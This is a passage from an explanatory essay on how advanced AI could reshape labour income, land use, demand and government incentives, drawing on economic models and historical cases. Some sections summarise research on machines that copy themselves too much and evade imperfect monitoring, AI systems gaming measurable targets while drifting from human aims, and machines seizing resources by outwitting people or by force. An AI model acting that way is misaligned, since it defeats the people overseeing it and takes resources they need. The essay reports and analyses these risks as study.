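Imas accepts that this could push the labour share to zero if new products appear fast enough. He thinks the share may well fall, but expects human-made goods and services to remain a substantial part of the economy. Neither economist can settle the question yet because, as Imas told Patel, nobody has collected data on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person involved in most jobs.

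Serving other people would tie workers to the AI sector only if the sector's owners bought their services. Patel pointed out that people who earn a living by serving one another will also want machine-made goods, so some of their money will go to the AI sector, while machines have no use for human services such as serving coffee. The money would return only if the owners spent it on those services. Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries, and worries more about poorer ones that depend on making standardised goods for export.

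### What the American figures show in late 2026

AI is improving quickly at work that people currently get paid for. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. These scores don't show whether clients have stopped hiring freelancers. Many jobs also can't easily be divided into separate projects like these, with a clear end product.

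Employment figures give some sign of weaker demand for office workers. Research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, as would be expected if the Missing Junior Loop had begun.

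The researchers warn that AI may not explain all of the decline, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since the decline began only about five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less office work than it can now.

More recent figures point the other way. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the job openings rate rose to 4.6% in October, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, two fields that AI is supposed to threaten. But the hiring rate did not rise, and one month of openings is weak evidence of a recovery.

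The US labour share has also kept falling. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share, but most of the fall happened too early for AI to have caused it. Fortune (2026) reported that the same measure fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, so nearly four-fifths of the decline since 1980 had happened by then.

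The labour share fell by the other 1.8 percentage points in a single year, about twelve times the earlier average pace. AI could have contributed without replacing anyone, since a surge in chipmakers' profits lowers the labour share even if every worker keeps the same job and pay. Quarterly figures also fluctuate and may be revised.

Some of the income that doesn't go to employees goes to people other than company owners. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, points out that in the official accounts some of it is the income of self-employed people. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds that the accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn if they let out their homes. Rental income, which includes this notional rent, grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Expensive housing can therefore lower the labour share even if AI has no effect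 on it.

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, come closer to isolating AI's effect in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, measuring each one's exposure to AI from records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations declined by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the highest-paid showed no significant effect.

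The comparison controls for anything that affected all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not for other changes that hit the exposed occupations harder. For example, low-paid service workers got unusually fast pay rises just after the pandemic, and some of the later slowdown may be the end of those rises.

Lower pay with little change in employment would resemble what happened when telephone operators' work was automated. Imas told Patel that the automation took from about 1920 to 1940, and that the operators found other work at lower pay. The unemployment rate would not have shown most of their loss.

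## Whether an AI sector could do without human customers

People whose pay falls, as the telephone operators' did, also have less to spend. An AI enclave would still need somebody to buy its output, but the buyers don't have to be workers. A common objection to the idea of such an enclave assumes that they do, and concludes that if AI takes over most people's work, hardly anyone will be able to buy what it produces and growth will stall.

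### Who could buy instead of workers

Suppose an economy can produce 100 a year. Workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, and both groups spend everything they receive, so companies sell all they make. Automation then cuts wages to 20. If owners go on spending 40, total sales drop to 60, and after paying 20 in wages the owners still make a profit of 40. Each company cut its payroll to earn more, but owners as a group gained nothing and the economy shrank by two-fifths.

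If the owners spend 80 instead, companies sell the full 100 again. Total sales are the same whether the money goes on yachts or data centres. A government could also keep sales at 100 by taxing 40 of profit that would otherwise sit idle and spending it. In the second section's economy of self-running machines, workers bought nothing, yet sales never ran short because owners spent all their profit on new machines.

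So growth stalls only if the income that workers lose goes to people or companies that don't spend it. That could still happen. Household spending is around 70% of US GDP, so if it fell by half, all other spending would have to more than double, from 30% of the original GDP to 65%, to make up the loss. Even if other buyers eventually appeared, there could be a slump first, because restaurants can't quickly become chip factories. Investment is also less steady than household spending. Owners build chip factories because they expect to sell chips, and if the chips are only used to equip more factories, a loss of confidence could end the boom at once.

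CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a widely read essay from February 2026, describes such a slump. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and presented as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI produces "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. Its white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so layoffs cut sales and companies respond with more layoffs. Unemployment in the scenario reaches 10.2%, according to *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

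The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that this would require owners to spend none of their extra income. It argued that profits get reinvested, paid out, taxed or spent, and that cheaper production lowers prices, so people can buy more. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports a less comforting reply from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in industrialising Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Citadel's argument is a good one against a permanent collapse in sales, but it doesn't show that workers would share in the growth.

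AI systems might also buy from one another. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, producing datasets and workflows for other agents rather than for people. In the *AI Agent Economics* (2026) experiments, agents with limited resources that needed energy to keep running began to produce and trade without being instructed to. These experiments show that agents can trade, but not that they could pay for real electricity and chips without a human or company backing them.

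Today, when an AI agent buys something, it is normally buying for its user. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss making agents legal persons, which would require them to hold assets of their own. They also point out that agents shopping for people may misjudge what those people want. If the mistakes are all biased in the same direction, for example towards certain marketplaces, prices will no longer reflect what people want. People could then still provide the money but have less influence over what companies produce.

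### Korinek's economy of people and machines

Economists normally treat people as the economy's customers and machines as its equipment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction and treats both as "entities" that absorb resources and supply something useful. A person absorbs food and housing and supplies labour. A machine absorbs electricity and spare parts and supplies its own kind of work. Total output is:

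Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

L^h and L^m are the amounts of work that humans and machines supply, and A^h and A^m measure how productive that work is. T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. F is the production function, which gives the output from any combination of the three. People and machines then divide the output between them:

X^h + X^m = Y

Here X^h is everything that people absorb, and X^m is everything that machines absorb. The machines' share of output is what economists usually call investment in machines. Neither equation requires the human share to be above zero.

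Korinek's "absorption frontier" is the set of combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy could sustain indefinitely. To illustrate its shape with made-up numbers, suppose one machine does the work of nine people, and each person or machine needs 1 unit of output a year to keep going. Output is 10 × √(people + 9 × machines). The square root reflects the limited supply of land and energy.

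| Machines | People the economy can sustain | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 225 | 300 |
| 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 525 | 175 | 700 |
| 900 | 0 | 900 |

Up to about 200 machines, each extra machine produces more than it uses, so the economy can support more people. Korinek calls such machines "symbiotic" for humans. Past that number, machines crowd people out even though output keeps rising. If a machine did only one person's work, the economy could sustain 100 people and machines in total, and every machine would displace a person.

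The last row is a machine-only economy, in which all output goes to maintaining and replacing machines. If statisticians counted that upkeep as investment, GDP would be nine times as high as in the first row. Net domestic product, which subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, would be zero.

The frontier shows what an economy could sustain. Korinek argues that where the economy ends up depends on who commands the resources. Machines could gain that command under existing property rules if they started with their own assets, or if they were more productive or more patient savers than people. They could also take resources without paying, as computer viruses already do. They wouldn't need to be conscious for any of this. Korinek worries most about competition for the fixed factor, and the remedies he lists include a guaranteed subsistence income.

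A machine-only economy also requires machines that can do all the work of maintaining themselves. People still mine the metals, build the power stations and repair the equipment, so the AI sector cannot yet do without human workers. Selling more to households would not preserve this need for workers, which is separate from any need for customers.

### How machines could crowd out consumer goods

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how an economy could end up producing nothing for people even if they own the machines and want to buy things.

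In the model, each firm has one machine, which lasts for one round of production. People supply a fixed total amount of electricity and decide how much each machine gets. A machine can make consumer goods or new machines. Its software directs it to make a set number of copies of itself first, each with the same software, and then use its remaining capacity to make consumer goods.

An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, enough to replace itself. Suppose it gets enough electricity to make 3 units of output, one new machine and 2 units of consumer goods. If a small software error then produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies and 1.99 units of consumer goods, consumers would barely notice, but the faulty machine's descendants would multiply while the efficient machines only replaced themselves.

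The outcome depends on how well buyers understand the machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies of themselves. Giving those machines enough electricity to multiply is then unprofitable, so they do not spread, and an efficient economy can be stable. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all of them get the same electricity and those that copy themselves too much take over. The only stable outcome in that case is an economy that produces nothing but machines.

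Ely and Szentes then let buyers see how many copies each machine made, but with some measurement error. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones. An efficient machine's reading can fall anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Buyers scrap the new machines made by any machine whose reading is above 1.1.

If measurement errors follow a simple triangular distribution, buyers have a 12.5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.05 copies. Its descendants die out because 1.05 × 0.875 is less than 1. But buyers have only a 0.5% chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies, and its descendants still multiply because 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because there is always some smaller excess that buyers hardly ever catch. Ely and Szentes prove that with any measurement error of the kind they assume,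 the only stable outcome again has no consumer goods.

The proof does not establish how long this would take. In the example, the faulty machines take about 140 generations to double in number. If measurement were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading kind would take nearly 14,000 generations. The proof also requires errors close to the maximum to be very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and its descendants would die out.

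The model's result also depends on each machine copying its own software, so that errors pass from one generation to the next. Companies today can install software from a master copy and check that every bit matches, which would stop errors from being passed on this way. The model applies better to AI systems that help train their successors, an example Ely and Szentes give, because a newly trained system has no master copy to match.

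Ely and Szentes write that consumers "play little role" in their model, although consumers own all the firms and all the electricity. In the machine-only outcome, people go on supplying electricity at a price of zero. Long before that point, real owners would notice that there was nothing left to buy, even if they could not tell which machines were at fault. They could cut off the power or go back to simpler machines that they understood. In the model, each firm responds only to prices, and no government or group of owners exists to act on the overall decline.

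The result is therefore a weak forecast, but it shows that production may stop serving people even if they have money and want to spend it. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar danger without self-copying machines. In their "Hollow Economy", AI systems use up real resources to score well on whatever people can measure, while drifting further from what people wanted.

### How automation could cause a slump

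Many of the companies now adopting AI need human customers, even if an AI sector could eventually do without them. Each saves money by cutting its own payroll but relies on other companies' workers as customers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every firm faces this problem. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so replacing the worker saves 70. The worker earns back 30 of the lost 100 elsewhere, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products. So the industry loses sales of 35. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automated bears only 3.5 of this loss, and its rivals bear the other 31.5.

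Each further job is harder to automate, so firms eventually stop, but well past the level that would maximise their combined profit. With these numbers and a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for the group. If AI cost 70, replacing a worker would save only 30, less than the 35 in lost sales. The firms would then be better off together if none of them automated, but each would still gain by automating, no matter what its rivals did. Foreseeing the problem therefore does not help them avoid it.

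Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If owners spend some of their profits there, excess automation shrinks but does not disappear. But money that one industry loses isn't necessarily lost to the whole economy, since owners may spend it on servers or houses instead. The model is therefore better evidence that industries selling to workers could automate too much than that total output would fall.

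Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, because cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs have not been large or fast enough for this test. Lichtenberg reported in February 2026 that Bank of America analysts had found the opposite pattern, with profits rising relative to wages.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, study a region whose service firms, such as law offices and design studios, buy AI from a supplier elsewhere. The title refers to the theory that factories in a poor country may become profitable only if many open together, because each factory's workers are customers of the others. Banerjee and Wang ask whether this process could run in reverse as firms replace their staff with AI.

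Automating eliminates most or all of a firm's fixed payroll, but the firm then pays its AI supplier a larger share of every sale. Suppose customers from outside the region spend 70 a year with each firm, and a full team costs 40. Workers spend half their pay on local services, which adds 20 to each firm's sales if every firm keeps its team. AI fees take 10% of sales at a firm with a team and 60% at a fully automated one. The owners live elsewhere and spend their profits there.

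| | If all other firms keep their teams | If all other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | 90 | 70 |
| Profit from keeping a team | 41 | 23 |
| Profit from automating | 36 | 28 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Both outcomes are stable, although every firm earns 41 if they all keep their teams and only 28 if they all automate. In the poorer outcome, firms automate because sales are too low to support a team, and sales are low because the other firms have no teams.

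In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate too much whatever their rivals do, so it would take a lasting tax or similar pressure to restrain them. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms would keep their teams if the others did, so temporary support could be enough to restore the better outcome. Expectations also matter more in this second model, where firms at the same starting point may rebuild their teams if they expect local demand to recover, or automate if they expect it to shrink.

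The two models also differ on the effect of local ownership. In Banerjee and Wang's model, local ownership keeps profits in the region but doesn't stop AI fees from leaving. In the example, it would be enough to escape the trap. If owners lived locally and spent half their profits on local services, sales at automated firms would be 87.5, and a firm could raise its profit from 35 to 38.75 by rebuilding its team. But the trap can arise at any level of local ownership, and under some conditions more local ownership widens the range of technologies that can cause it. Quick re-employment would help in either model, as long as displaced workers spent their new earnings locally.

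These fees are leakage from the region and income for the AI sector. In the example with outside owners, automation cuts each firm's sales from 90 to 70 while raising its payments to the AI supplier from 9 to 42. If the supplier spends that money on chips and power stations, the AI sector can grow while the region declines. The reverse big push is therefore a weak objection to an AI enclave, and could help one form. But the AI sector would also suffer if such regions were its main customers and their sales kept falling.

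### What people lose when nobody needs their custom

Customers have some power over companies that depend on them, because they can take their money elsewhere. A boycott by households could ruin an AI company that gets 70% of its revenue from them, but if they provide only 1%, its managers might accept the loss and sell the computing capacity those households had used to another AI company.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes the danger of corporations that run without people. Such corporations might begin in finance or manufacturing, perhaps because their founders want greater efficiency, and later take over mining and other raw material production. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would lose what Critch and Krueger call their "trade leverage", meaning they could no longer influence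 these corporations by refusing to work for them or buy from them.

Critch and Krueger regard this as a danger to human survival. A machine economy could use up resources or produce waste on a scale that harmed people, even if no machine were hostile to them. People would depend on the corporations to protect the environment and provide assistance for reasons other than profit. This could happen without anyone choosing it, because each founder would have automated only one company.

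Critch and Krueger present this as a possibility to guard against and do not estimate how likely it is. Besides doing without human customers, the corporations would have to supply all their own inputs, and governments would have to let them keep control of their property. An AI sector that no longer needed household spending but relied on human engineers or public land would still have to deal with people, though perhaps only a few.

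### How much cheap AI would make up for

Unlike most mines, the AI sector sells to the people around it, so they could gain from cheaper goods even if it paid them nothing. Suppose a household spends 100 a year, of which 20 goes on services like legal advice and tuition, and AI makes these 90% cheaper. The same purchases now cost 82. If its income stays at 100, the household can buy about 22% more than before. But if its income falls by more than 18%, it can no longer afford what it used to buy. Even if AI made these services free, the household would save only 20, so in the short run its gain depends more on how much of its budget AI can make cheaper than on how far the prices fall.

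Korinek expects the cost of what machines need to fall faster than the cost of what people buy, because the things people buy take more human labour to produce. Some prices may even rise, as house prices did near data centres. If robots could build homes and care for the elderly, AI could lower a much larger share of a household's costs, though land for the homes would stay scarce.

Lower costs also have to reach customers. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms charge as much as they can before customers would switch to a basic AI service, so buyers gain nothing extra when a firm automates. Strong competition between AI suppliers would pass more of the savings on to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which counts money income, understates what consumers gain when AI produces more and prices fall. Neither model can therefore show whether people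 would be worse off once cheaper goods are counted.

Cheap goods are the best reason to think that an AI enclave would be better for its neighbours than a mine was. But they help least the people who lose the most income. A bookkeeper who keeps 90% of her pay may be better off overall, but if she loses all of it, she can't buy even very cheap services without savings or help from somebody else.

The same problem could affect a whole community. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models agents that can produce things for themselves or buy from each other, and finds that trade can settle into a pattern where only one of them buys. A town that bought AI services every year but had nothing to sell in return would have to draw on savings, sell its land or rely on transfers from outside.

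Some AI systems would remain useful even then. Hadfield and Koh note that developers release some models for people to download and run on their own computers. A town with such a model could keep using it for advice or teaching without paying the developer for each use, as long as the town had electricity and working computers.

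## Whether excluded people could keep an economy of their own

Free AI models would help a town much more if its people could still feed and house themselves. A common reassurance is that excluded people could do this. Even if AI companies need nothing from a farmer and a tailor, the farmer can still sell food to the tailor and spend the money on clothes. On this view, they don't gain from growth elsewhere, but they are no poorer than before.

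Restrepo's imagined AGI-free zone is a formal version of this argument. He assumes that the workers who go there are a representative group, which matters because the zone needs farmers, builders and doctors in roughly the old proportions. If AI displaced mainly office workers, a zone made up of them would have too few people to grow food.

### What the argument assumes

The zone would also need land, energy and tools, none of which is a separate input in Restrepo's model. People would have to keep paying for homes and workshops they didn't own. They would need practical skills, which they might have stopped teaching one another once AI could do the work. They would also need courts, a currency and roads, which a poor community might struggle to pay for if the AI sector contributed nothing.

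Cheap AI goods are a less obvious problem, and they do the most harm when the AI sector wants something from only some of the excluded people. If it wanted nothing from any of them, its goods could not undercut theirs for long, because they would have nothing to pay with once their savings ran out. But if a company rents the farmer's field for a data centre, the farmer can afford cheap clothes made by robots, and the tailor loses a customer. The tailor also loses her food supplier, because nobody is farming the field any more. This leaves her worse off than if the company had wanted nothing from either of them.

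In the online discussion *Can Homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's*, one participant asks whether people would have to agree not to trade with outsiders. Another suggests the Old Order Amish, a religious community in North America, as the closest precedent. The Amish trade mostly with one another and avoid much modern technology. Their strict values lead them to turn down convenient goods, and their neighbours leave them alone, but people who ended up outside the AI economy by accident might not have such values or such neighbours.

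### When the AI sector wants the land

Suppose a valley has ten farming households and ten craft households. Each farm produces 20 baskets of food a year and each household eats 10, so the farmers swap their spare food for clothes and tools. An AI company then offers to rent fields for solar panels, for the equivalent of 30 baskets a year per field. A farmer who owns a field gains 10 baskets a year by accepting.

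If four farmers accept, the valley grows 120 baskets instead of 200. Those four farmers can import their food, but the 120 baskets feed only the other six farming households and six of the craft households. The remaining four craft households can import food only if the farmers who rented out their fields still buy clothes and tools from them. If those farmers buy cheaper AI-made goods instead, the four craft households have nothing to live on, even though the valley's income from crops and rent has risen from 200 to 240.

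Each farmer's result depends on who owns the field. The table gives yearly income in baskets, assuming a farmer who loses the field finds no other work.

| Who owns the field | Farmer, before | Farmer, after | Landlord or state, before | Landlord or state, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| A landlord who charges 5 in rent | 15 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| The state, which charges no rent | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

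Total income from the field rises by 10 in every case, so valley-wide figures would not distinguish the cases. A tenant could keep the field only by paying 30 for land that yields 20. Farmers could match the company's offer if food prices rose by 50%, but craft households would then bear the cost. Many farmers in poor countries are closest to the case in the last row, because they use land by custom, without legal title.

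*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) reaches a similar result for a whole economy. If machines can replace workers but production also needs land or another input in fixed supply, that supply eventually limits growth. Real wages fall, and the owners of the scarce input collect the gains. Even if production needs no scarce input, workers can lose through housing, because rich owners take the homes near the city centre and workers move to the outskirts and spend longer commuting.

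### Whether land would stay scarce

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out when people could survive such competition in the long run. In his model, as machines keep improving, the value of human work and the number of people both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- AI systems own nothing, and people keep all the income from land and other fixed factors.
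- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that people's goods require.
- Human labour remains essential for something that AI systems cannot do without.

Excluded people could keep a separate economy only if the AI economy left them the land and water they need. Data centres in a desert might do so, since few people want to farm there. But solar panels on good farmland would displace crops, and cooling systems that use a town's water would leave less for its residents.

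AI could also make land more expensive without using any, because people who spend less on other things can spend more on housing. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with automated goods, land and everything else. The total rent on land is:

total rent = (β / γ) × (resources − spending on automated goods)

Here β and γ measure how strongly people want land and other goods, and "resources" means everything available for uses other than land. Suppose β and γ are equal and resources are 100. If automation cuts spending on automated goods from 40 to 10, total rent rises from 60 to 90. But if those goods become so cheap that people buy far more and spend 60 on them, rent falls to 40. Cheaper AI therefore does not always push up rents. The model leaves out any demand for land from the AI sector, which would add to the upward pressure on rents.

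Song also shows how ownership determines who gets to use the land. Once people's consumption of automated goods has settled, and if β and γ are equal, each person's share of land use is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of all other purchasing power. In a community of 100 people, someone with an average share of both uses 1% of the land. If she loses all her other income, she can still use 0.5% by renting out half her plot. If she also owned no land, she could use almost none.

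Technology might ease the shortage of land. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that as more income goes to landowners, inventors will concentrate on getting more out of each piece of land. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) sets out a simple model in which AGI makes every input reproducible, so land no longer limits growth. That assumption may be reasonable for factories, but people would still want homes in particular places.

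### Wages below subsistence

In 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that AGI could push human wages below what a person needs to stay alive. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok describes Barnett's model in a reply, *What about the horses*. In the model, AI can replace people in any job, so adding billions of AI agents has the same effect as adding a huge number of workers. Wages fall because each worker has less equipment to use. Investors respond by building more factories and machines, which brings wages back up, but this could take a long time. If the best factory sites are already in use, wages may never fully recover.

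Korinek's 2018 model gives a sense of how large the effect could be. It leaves out factories and treats land as the only other input:

output = land^α × (human work + machine work)^(1 − α)

In a competitive economy, α is the share of income that goes to landowners. Suppose machines increase the total amount of work a thousandfold. If α is 10%, wages halve and the rent on each plot rises about 500-fold. If α is 30%, wages fall by 87% and rents rise about 126-fold.

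Better technology could make up for this. Doubling the economy's overall productivity would cancel the halving of wages in the first case. Barnett accepts that AGI might speed up innovation enough to more than compensate workers, but he thinks innovation has limits and that wages could crash once it slows. His argument is only about wages, and he is optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

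Economists can reach a much more hopeful conclusion if they assume that no input is in fixed supply. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) also assumes that doubling every input doubles output, that markets are competitive and that interest rates stay constant. Better technology must then raise the real wage of at least one type of worker, and of all workers if people can move freely between occupations. The paper acknowledges that this result may fail if something other than labour becomes scarce, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, because the owners of that resource could take the gains. Much of the disagreement with Barnett is therefore about whether land, energy or minerals will limit production, which depends on geology and engineering as well as on how capable AI becomes.

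Tabarrok questions a different assumption, that people and AI are perfect substitutes. If they were, an AI system that could replace ten programmers could also replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even university graduates and other workers are not perfect substitutes for each other. Because AI's advantage over people varies from job to job, people have room to specialise, although Tabarrok admits that this does not guarantee higher wages.

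This is a good objection to treating AI agents as extra people, but it doesn't remove the competition for land. If a piano teacher's earnings rise from 100 to 120 while her rent doubles from 50 to 100, she is much poorer despite her higher wage, with 20 left for everything else instead of 50. Wages below subsistence would be most dangerous for people without land, since a family with its own farm could still grow food.

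### How settlers took land in Southern Rhodesia

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows how a modern sector can undermine a separate economy beside it. The British South Africa Company took control of the territory in search of gold. When it found less than it had hoped, it encouraged Europeans to settle there as farmers. The settlers needed workers, but Africans who could live off their own land had little reason to accept low wages.

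Arrighi's *The Political Economy of Rhodesia* is the best-known account of how the settlers obtained workers. *The development of settler agriculture in British Africa revisited* (Green 2016) describes the policies behind this. The colonial administration set up the first Native Reserves, areas of land for Africans, in 1894. In 1909, to move more people into the reserves, it introduced a charge for Africans who rented European-owned land in exchange for anything other than their labour. As settler farming became profitable between the world wars, land rose in value and farmers evicted many of their tenants. The reserves became so crowded that people could no longer live by farming alone and had to look for paid work. Lewis noted that taxes in colonial Africa could have a similar effect, because people needed wages to pay them.

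Historians disagree about how much the crowding mattered. Real wages in mining and farming stagnated during the first four decades of the twentieth century, even as the number of workers grew. Arrighi argued that the policies had increased the supply of labour whatever employers paid. Paul Mosley found no correlation between how productive the reserves were and how many workers came from them. He thought employers had kept wages low by recruiting migrants from further away. Green considers both explanations consistent with theory but calls Mosley's wage figures weak.

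Clarke (1976) thinks Arrighi largely succeeded in showing that political measures were crucial. He points out that even William Barber, who had applied Lewis's model to the colony, admitted that employers paid less than it cost to support the workforce. Presumably workers' families made up the difference by growing their own food, in which case the separate economy survived but subsidised the settlers.

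Green also finds that the evictions were far from complete. Labour tenants, who worked for a farmer for one to four months a year in return for a plot of land, never made up less than 35% of the workforce on settler farms between 1900 and 1960. Many African families kept some access to land because settlers needed their labour.

An AI company that wanted land but not workers would not need to push people into employment, but it would also have no reason to take on labour tenants, who work in return for staying on their plots. A family's legal right to its land would therefore matter much more. Owners with secure title could refuse to sell or hold out for a good price, while people with only customary rights would depend on the government to defend those rights.

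### Damage to land that people keep

People can keep their land and still lose part of what it produces. Aragón and Rud, who found that incomes rose around the Yanacocha mine, later studied how mining affected nearby farms. According to *The Local Economic Impact of Mineral Mining in Africa* (2021), they found that mining considerably reduced farm productivity, by harming either farmworkers' health or the soil and crops. These losses might outweigh the local gains from mining. The 2021 paper also cites research on Burkina Faso's gold boom, where small-scale mines benefited the local economy but industrial mines did not.

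A farmer whose harvest shrinks because of pollution may receive nothing, whereas one who rents out a field at least receives the rent. The AI sector could cause similar harm through the power stations that supply its data centres or the water used to cool them. Secure title to the land would not protect the farmer without a right to clean air and water and a way to claim compensation.

### Korinek's three policy options

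Korinek lists three policies for a future in which people and machines compete for scarce resources. The government could pay everyone a subsistence income, steer technological progress, or reserve some restricted property rights for people.

A subsistence income would cost less if technology made necessities cheaper, but it would have to rise with rents. In the valley, a payment that covered 10 baskets would buy fewer than 7 if food became 50% more expensive. Steering technology could mean supporting research into AI that uses less land and energy, which would leave more for people, but this might come too late for those already losing their homes or farms.

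Reserved property rights deal with the competition most directly, because AI companies cannot outbid people for land they aren't allowed to buy or rent. If the valley had such a rule, the craft households would keep their food supply and their customers. But each farmer who owned a field would give up the extra 10 baskets a year the company offered, and some would try to evade the rule, perhaps by renting to a neighbour who secretly represented the company. A looser rule could let owners rent out their land for a year at a time but never sell it. They would receive the higher rent and could take the land back later, but the craft households would lose their protection.

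Any such rule also needs a government able and willing to enforce it. Korinek notes that machines might take resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. The owners of AI could also change the rules in their favour. In Southern Rhodesia, the reserves were officially set aside for Africans, but the colonial administration decided their size and wanted the rest of the land for settlers.

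Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even powerful AI systems would have a reason to respect people's property. If they took it by force, every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. He therefore recommends giving AI systems property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. This conflicts with Korinek's first condition for human survival, that AI systems own nothing.

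Other people's fear that their own property will be taken next also protects a group less when the powerful can treat that group separately. In Southern Rhodesia, settlers kept investing in their farms while Africans lost land, because the settlers had no reason to think they would lose theirs too.

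## What happens when governments do not need their people's work

A rule that reserves land or income for people helps them only if a government enforces it. Governments have practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because they depend on taxes from people's work and need soldiers and officials. Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government no longer needs those taxes.

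### How oil changes a government's incentives

A rentier state lives mainly on resource income rather than on taxing its people's work. Rent, in this sense, is income far above the cost of producing something, such as the gap between the price of a barrel of oil and the cost of pumping it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the term's modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that received large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, added that the rent must go directly to the state, and that only a few people help to produce it while the rest spend it or hand it out.

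AI fits the last part of this definition best. The other parts fit less well, because American AI companies sell a great deal at home, and their profits reach the government only if it taxes them.

Many historians argue that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because kings were trying to tax them. A government with enough oil can leave people largely untaxed, which gives them less reason to ask how it spends its money. Ross cites research showing that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and demands for representation grew. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that taxation had led to democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure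 for democracy.

Oil money can also pay for jobs and favours that keep people loyal, and for official organisations that take the place of independent ones. It pays for soldiers and police too. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Oil can weaken people's influence even if the government does none of this. In most countries, more people go to school and take skilled jobs as the economy grows, and people whose skills are scarce can bargain with those in power. But an oil industry can make a country rich without employing many skilled workers. AI that did most skilled work could weaken people's influence in the same way in countries where people already have the skills.

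### The ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler cares only about money and staying in power. The ruler will spend more on people as long as:

revenue gained + security gained > cost

The revenue is the extra tax that healthier or better-educated people pay over their lives. The security is the amount the ruler would pay for the resulting fall in the risk of losing power in an election or a revolt. This amount can be negative, because educated people may find it easier to organise against the government.

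The table uses made-up figures for a ruler deciding whether to spend 100 on schools.

| | Revenue gained | Security gained | Total | Build the schools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat who lives on income tax | 90 | 20 | 110 | Yes |
| Oil-funded autocrat with weak opponents | 40 | −10 | 30 | No |
| Oil-funded autocrat who fears a revolt | 40 | 80 | 120 | Yes |
| AI-funded autocrat who fears a revolt | 0 | 80 | 80 | No |
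| AI-funded government that voters can remove | 0 | 120 | 120 | Yes |

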